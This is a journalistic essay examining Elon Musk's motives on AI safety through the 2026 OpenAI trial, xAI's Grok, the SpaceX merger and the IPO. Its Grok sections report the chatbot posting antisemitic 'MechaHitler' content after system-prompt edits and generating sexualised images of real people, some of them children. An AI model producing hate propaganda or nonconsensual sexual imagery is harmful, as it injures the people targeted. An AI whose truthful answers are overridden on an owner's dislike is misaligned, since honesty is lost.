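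The trial opened in Oakland with jury selection on 27 April 2026, and Musk began testifying the next day. He said he did not want a "Terminator" outcome and hoped for something more like "Star Trek". According to Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI*, he argued that people could only be safe if those building AGI were "unencumbered by having to create financial returns". He also said he had met President Obama in 2015 to warn him about AI. He said Neuralink's goal was to make AI safe by joining people with it, and again described SpaceX as life insurance. He thus gave two of his own companies a part in saving humanity while presenting himself as AI's guardian, a habit Marx has been describing for years.

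William Savitt, OpenAI's lead lawyer, argued that Musk was at least as interested in profiting from AGI as anyone at OpenAI, and had accepted a for-profit company as long as he expected to control it. The negotiations of 2017 and 2018 support this argument. Savitt did not attack Musk's fear of AGI, but he did ask whether anyone but Musk had ever said that the Obama meeting was about AI safety. Musk admitted that xAI is a for-profit company but did not have to elaborate, because its owner, SpaceX, was in the quiet period before a share offering.

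Musk did badly when Savitt asked what he knew about OpenAI's safety work. He answered that the company could not be safe because it sought a profit. When Savitt asked about its "safety card", an informal name for a developer's report on a model's capabilities and safety tests, Musk asked why it would be a card. It is odd that someone who had sued over safety knew so little about it, or pretended not to know. His only real argument was about profit, and it also applies to xAI.

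Nobody at the trial was able to argue at length about whether AI might kill everyone. Musk's side had called Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who has warned about this for years, but the judge said that existential risk was outside the scope of the trial, which was about a charity and its money. TechRadar's *This is a real risk, we all could die* also describes her cutting off a discussion of extinction.

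The timing of the suit mattered most. Hoodline (2026), citing CNN, reports that Microsoft's lawyer showed the jury a 2020 post in which Musk wrote that "OpenAI is essentially captured by Microsoft", so he had doubts about the company's direction more than three years before he sued. On 18 May the nine jurors took two hours to find that he had missed the deadline, which Goldman (2026), in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*, gives as three years. The jury was only advisory, but OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) explains that Gonzalez Rogers adopted its finding and dismissed his claims. She said a substantial amount of evidence supported the finding.

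### What the verdict leaves undecided

The verdict form published in The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a "calendar technicality"* (2026) shows that the jurors answered only questions about the deadline. They did not decide whether OpenAI had promised Musk to remain a non-profit, whether Altman and Brockman had enriched themselves at a charity's expense, or why Musk sued, and suing too late is consistent with either good or bad motives.

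The timing of Musk's lawsuit fits jealousy and fear of AI about equally well. He complained about Microsoft in 2020 but went to court only after ChatGPT had made OpenAI famous and he had founded a competitor. The delay looks suspicious, and OpenAI blames jealousy and regret. But OpenAI was much less powerful in 2020, so if Musk was afraid of what it might build, he had more reason to act once it was succeeding.

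xAI is better evidence, because it shows what Musk did when the choice was his. He founded a for-profit company, and his excuse is that a pause was unrealistic and someone careful had to compete. OpenAI's lawyers said almost the same about their client, that it had to restructure to keep up with Google DeepMind. Musk can't accept this excuse for himself and reject it for Altman unless he also thinks that he is the more trustworthy of the two. He probably does think so. That fits a man who is sincerely afraid of AI and wants to be the one who controls it, which was Sutskever and Brockman's worry back in 2017. It doesn't fit his testimony that only people free of the profit motive can build AGI safely.

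The record gives mixed support to Marx's argument that Musk's stories about the future serve his companies. Musk's warnings did nothing obvious for his businesses in 2014 and 2015, when he was giving money away. After March 2023 they suited his commercial interests, since any doubt about OpenAI could help xAI. Musk may well have feared AI before he had a business interest in warning about it.

Musk announced on X that he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, and complained that he had lost on a "calendar technicality". Isaac thinks "technicality" is too strong, because the time limit is a matter of law and was one of the main points in the case. Musk would have to get the finding on timing overturned before any court considered the rest of his claims. Isaac thinks Musk could technically win, but also benefits from keeping the case in court as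 long as possible. At the time, OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public.

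## What xAI and Grok show about Musk's motives

Musk founded xAI with a theory of why its models would be safe. In April 2023, he told Fox News that he was working on a "TruthGPT" that would try to understand the universe. According to The Decoder (2023), he reasoned that such an AI would be unlikely to wipe out humanity because people are an interesting part of the universe. He compared this to humans respecting chimpanzees and not exterminating them. In July, he said xAI would try to make its AI "maximally curious" and would not explicitly program morality into it. TechCentral quotes him calling this the best thing he could come up with "from an AI safety standpoint".

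It isn't a good theory. People find chimpanzees interesting but have still cut down their forests and used them in medical experiments. A curious superintelligence could study a few humans and put the rest of the planet to other uses. Musk may have believed the theory anyway, and nobody had a proven way to make superintelligence safe in 2023. What xAI built is better evidence of how seriously he took the theory.

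xAI released Grok to a small group of testers that November. The company said it had modelled the chatbot on *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*, the novel in which Musk found his purpose as a teenager, and had given it "a rebellious streak". Fortune's *xAI's 'rebellious' Grok chatbot may amuse Elon Musk and his fans* remarked that a sarcastic chatbot was a strange first demonstration of safe AI. xAI also promised that Grok would answer "spicy questions" that most other AI systems reject. It had trained the model for only two months, as Field, in *Under Musk, the Grok disaster was inevitable*, points out. Field traces the project to Musk's fear of missing out on AI and his campaign against "wokeness", and neither has much to do with curiosity about the universe.

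### The antisemitic posts of July 2025

By mid-2025 some of Grok's answers were annoying Musk. One was that right-wing political violence in America had been more frequent and more deadly than left-wing violence since 2016. This was true, according to NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025), but Musk accused Grok of "parroting legacy media" and promised to change it.

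Over a weekend in early July, xAI added lines to Grok's system prompt, the standing instructions that guide a chatbot's answers. xAI told Grok to assume that media viewpoints were biased, and not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. By Tuesday 8 July, Grok was posting under the name "MechaHitler", sneering at a user's Jewish-sounding surname and recommending Hitler to deal with "anti-white hate". xAI removed the line about political incorrectness that day and deleted many of the posts. Turkey blocked some access to Grok, and Poland planned to report xAI to the European Commission. In a smaller scandal in May, Grok had kept bringing up a false story of "white genocide" in South Africa, which xAI blamed on an unauthorised change to the prompt.

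Musk's plan for safe AI depended on Grok seeking the truth, but here he set out to change an accurate answer because he disliked it. He may sincerely think that the press misleads people, but an AI whose owner overrules its true answers is not the AI he described in 2023. The episode also showed how little control xAI had over Grok. Its staff changed a few sentences, and Grok produced a stream of Nazi propaganda that they then had to clean up. This was small and harmless compared with the loss of control Musk warns about, but one might expect a man with his fears to find it alarming.

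The next evening he presented Grok 4, a new model he called the smartest AI in the world. He admitted that the speed of progress was "in some ways a little terrifying", and asked whether AI would be good or bad for humanity. *Elon Musk says even if AI ultimately proves bad for humanity* (Hetzner, 2025) quotes him answering that he would like to be alive to see it even if it turned out badly, as he had also said in France two years earlier. He repeated his plan to put Grok into Tesla's humanoid robots. Hetzner concludes that Musk put speed before safety in trying to overtake Altman.

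Someone who thinks AI is coming whatever he does could well want to see it arrive. But the remark is hard to reconcile with Musk's reason for founding xAI, which was that someone careful had to compete.

xAI kept its most important customer, the Pentagon, despite the scandal. Less than a week after the posts, the Pentagon announced a contract worth up to $200 million, the same ceiling as its contracts with Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. It has since authorised Grok for use on its classified networks, as Ben Tarnoff mentioned to Hendrix (2026) in *Contemplating 'Muskism' and the Age of Trillionaires*.

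### The sexualised images and Marx's response

At the end of December 2025, X loosened the limits on Grok's image editing. Users could tag the chatbot under a photograph of a real person and ask it to put her in a bikini or remove her clothes. Disconnect, Marx's newsletter, cites an estimate that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, some of them of children. Silverman (2026), in *How Elon Musk Turned Grok Into a Pedo Chatbot*, cites a researcher's figure of more than 6,600 an hour, which would be about 1.7 million over 11 days.

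For some time xAI's only official response was an automatic email to journalists that read "Legacy media lies". User Mag complained that many newspapers had meanwhile reported that Grok had apologised, when they had only text from a chatbot and nobody at the company had said anything. Musk called the criticism an attack on free speech, according to AFP's *How AI ‘deepfakes’ became Elon Musk’s latest scandal* (2026). X's own rules already banned such images, including computer-generated ones, according to Lawfare.

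On 9 January X limited the tool to paying customers. Horvath, reporting for NBC News, found that Grok's replies on X had become more restrained but that its separate app and website would still undress people. The following week X announced "technological measures" to stop all users, including subscribers, from editing real people into revealing clothing. Armangau (2026) reported in *X bans sexually explicit Grok deepfakes* that the European Commission was not yet satisfied.

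Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok. Britain, the EU and others opened investigations, and California's governor asked the state's attorney general to hold xAI to account. French authorities searched X's Paris offices on 3 February. *The Trump Administration's Grok Dilemma* (Branch, 2026) describes how the US federal government largely did not intervene. By 11 May no investigation had concluded, although Britain and the EU had hurried to change their laws, according to *X's Grok deepfakes scandal has seen limber lawmaking eclipse regulatory response* (Figueiredo, 2026).

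Marx had covered the scandal twice by the end of January. Marx (2026), in *Elon Musk Profits Off Nonconsensual Deepfakes*, a podcast episode with the independent journalist Kat Tenbarge, presents it as Musk making money from the sexual exploitation of women and children. According to the Disconnect article, Musk reportedly asked for the looser limits himself and was pleased with the extra activity on X. The article adds that, as the outcry grew, the company put part of the tool behind a paywall, using the scandal to sell subscriptions.

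In the article, Marx wants countries such as Canada, Australia, Japan and Brazil to agree on common rules with Europe, so that tech companies cannot pressure one government at a time. The rules would restrict manipulative design and the algorithms that push content at people, raise moderation standards, and let regulators block a platform that refuses to comply, as Brazil did with X in 2024. Marx also wants public money for alternatives, perhaps run jointly by public broadcasters. Marx thinks banning all the big American platforms at once would be too great a shock, but makes an exception for X and thinks people should leave it if governments will not ban it.

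Marx's financial explanation is plausible but has little evidence behind it. The article gives no figure for what X earned, and the claim that Musk ordered the change rests on unnamed reports. A company could also have an innocent reason to limit a tool to subscribers, since it knows who they are. Still, X could have switched the tool off while working on a fix, and instead it kept charging for it. Money explains that decision better than a fear of superintelligence or a love of free speech does.

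### The two fears in Slobodian and Tarnoff's account

Quinn Slobodian, a historian, and Tarnoff, a technology writer, put more weight on what Musk believes. The title of their book, *Muskism*, is modeled on "Fordism", scholars' term for the system of mass production and mass consumption associated with Henry Ford. Ford's system depended on workers who were paid well enough to buy his cars. Tarnoff sums up what Musk sells as "sovereignty through technology". People and governments buy his batteries, rockets and satellites to become more self-reliant, but end up relying on him. Slobodian and Tarnoff think Musk offers ordinary people much less in return than Fordism did, and that he needs the state as a customer and partner.

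On Tech Won't Save Us in May 2026, Slobodian divided Musk's thinking about AI into two periods. From about 2015 Musk, influenced by Bostrom, feared a hostile superintelligence. He helped to found OpenAI and then started Neuralink, reasoning that people joined to machines might keep ahead of a purely digital mind. The second period began with ChatGPT's release at the end of 2022. Musk decided that the leading chatbots had absorbed exaggerated forms of anti-racism and feminism from their training data, and that the new danger was a "woke" AI. He feared it might kill off white men as an extreme form of affirmative action or, as he told the podcaster Joe Rogan, turn him into a woman of colour, so he built Grok to fight it.

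Tarnoff explained why anyone would believe this. He said that Musk means the phrase "woke mind virus" literally, and that he thinks phones and social media have joined people into "giant cybernetic collectives", which bad ideas can infect as a virus infects a computer network. Musk was already angry about the closure of his Fremont factory during the pandemic, and he and other tech executives felt threatened by the protests of 2020 and by Joe Biden's policies on unions and monopolies. He blamed all of this on the virus and concluded that he had to take over the points where people connect to the network, which include Twitter and, increasingly, chatbots.

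Marx admitted being "a bit skeptical" of this part of the book at first, but said it made much more sense once the authors had explained it, because Musk sees so much of the world in terms of computers. This explanation is quite different from the view that Musk's ideas mainly serve his companies.

The theory explains the events of July 2025 very well. Musk wanted Grok to distrust the media and say politically incorrect things, and xAI wrote almost exactly that into the prompt. But the theory divides Musk's fears into periods too neatly. He signed the pause letter in March 2023 and told a court in April 2026 that AI could kill everyone, so he did not stop fearing runaway AI when he began to fear woke AI. He may not separate the two fears, since a woke AI that exterminates white men would also be a superintelligence out of control.

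### Where belief and profit come apart

Much of what xAI has done would make sense whether Musk believes that a rival's AI threatens humanity or only wants a share of the market. Either way, he needs chips and electricity as fast as he can get them. Scientific American's *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI's Colossus* reports that regulators counted 69 temporary gas turbines at the Mississippi power plant that feeds one of the company's data centres in Memphis, Tennessee, more than double the number the company had acknowledged. This shows that Musk was in a hurry, which is consistent with either motive. Local people are fighting the plant over permits and pollution. The reporting is not Marx's, but it fits Marx's complaint that data centres do harm now while their owners talk about the future.

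Musk's motives are easier to tell apart when xAI has to choose between caution and speed. If he fears losing control of AI, xAI would be expected to test its models thoroughly and stop when something goes badly wrong. It launched Grok 4 a day after the MechaHitler posts. Fear of losing the AI race to rivals might also explain the launch, but only if Musk fears their AI far more than his own.

Fear of woke AI and the wish for profit favour different ways for Grok to talk. Businesses mostly want a chatbot that won't embarrass them, which is one reason Grok's rivals are so bland. Musk made Grok provocative and accepted the risk. That looks like conviction, although provocation also brings attention to X, and Musk knows how to use attention. The commercial explanation is stronger for the sexualised images, because digitally undressing strangers does nothing to defeat woke AI.

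A remark Tarnoff made on Marx's show makes it harder to treat belief and profit as opposing motives. He said that internet entrepreneurs in the 1990s made extravagant promises about technology, became very rich, and took their wealth as a kind of proof that they were right. If the same is true of Musk, his companies profit from his beliefs, and their success is also part of the reason he holds them. He would then have little reason to notice when a belief was only convenient.

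### The merger with SpaceX and the share sale

In February 2026 SpaceX bought xAI for $250 billion, creating a combined company worth about $1.25 trillion. Musk said the purpose was to put AI data centres in orbit, where they could run on solar power, and that this was "obviously the only way to scale" (Condon and O'Brien, *'Space-based AI is obviously the only way to scale'*, 2026). SpaceX, which had about 11,000 satellites in orbit by Tarnoff's count, filed plans for a million. Musk told employees that computing in space would compete on cost within two or three years, according to Semafor's *Musk merges xAI and SpaceX to form $1.2T company* (2026). Given his record of overoptimistic forecasts about self-driving cars, investors had reason to expect it to take several years longer.

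Sceptics saw the merger with SpaceX as a rescue of xAI. Tech Brew's *Mergers and X-quisitions* (2026) explains that xAI was burning cash and carried the debts of X. Much of the little revenue it had came from Musk's other companies, according to Bloomberg's *Musk's SpaceX Merger Provides Lifeline for Debt-Ridden xAI* (2026). Two and a half years after Musk had offered the world a safe, truth-seeking AI, his announcement of the merger did not mention Grok, xAI's main product, as Fortune (2026) noted.

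SpaceX then prepared to sell shares to the public. In its filing it claimed a potential market of $28 trillion and tied a pay package to establishing a colony on Mars, according to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk can't hear you over the sound of his $1.75 trillion IPO* (2026). On 4 June Marx discussed the sale with TechCrunch reporter Sean O'Kane. The episode, The Nation's *The SpaceX IPO Gives Elon Musk Even More Power* (2026), covers the "flimsy sci-fi ideas" Musk was using to justify the valuation and the changes in corporate governance rules that were giving him more power. A month earlier Tarnoff had described the same method to Marx as "financial fabulism", in which the founder tells a story about the future that is fantastic but just plausible enough for investors to put money into it. Tarnoff was tempted to call this what Musk does best.

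There was a serious case for buying the shares. SpaceX dominates rocket launches, and its satellite internet service, Starlink, has millions of paying customers. Data centres on the ground face power shortages and angry neighbours, as xAI had found around Memphis, and orbital ones would avoid both. Even an investor who thinks the idea will probably fail might buy if success would pay enough. Ben Thompson, who writes the business newsletter Stratechery, thought that no financial model justified the price, but that data centres in space were plausible and might be enough to justify it. His view is kinder than Marx's, but he agrees that the price depended on the story about orbital data centres. Scientific American agrees too, calling Starlink a real business but saying that the pitch depended on orbital data centres and the unfinished Starship rocket.

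The sale went well for Musk. SpaceX began trading on 12 June at an offer price of $135 a share, which valued it at $1.77 trillion and raised $75 billion, according to Nusca (2026). *Elon Musk says his trillionaire SpaceX IPO is 'inspiring' for humanity* reports that the total raised later passed $85 billion and that Musk became the world's first trillionaire. Technology insiders had told Nusca to expect a big jump in the share price and then a significant drop. The price did jump, and a week later *Understanding SpaceX's $2.4 Trillion Valuation and Its Ambitious Plans* (Miller, 2026) put the company's value at around $2.4 trillion. Not all the buyers had been persuaded by the story. Index funds, which have to buy whatever is in their index, bought roughly a quarter of the shares at the sale, according to Social Europe, which calls the valuation a fantasy.

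Musk kept a 42% stake and more than 85% of the votes, according to Fortune (2026). The Mars condition in the pay package does not prove that he believes in the colony, because he loses nothing he already has if nobody ever lives there. The sale does show that his visions of the future can be worth a great deal of money to him, as Marx has argued since 2022. But the visions that sold these shares were hopeful. Musk promised investors that he would "take the fiction out of science fiction" and create an inspiring future for everyone. About six weeks earlier, with the sale already in preparation, he had testified that AI could kill everyone. That testimony helped his case against OpenAI but was awkward for someone about to sell shares in an AI company.
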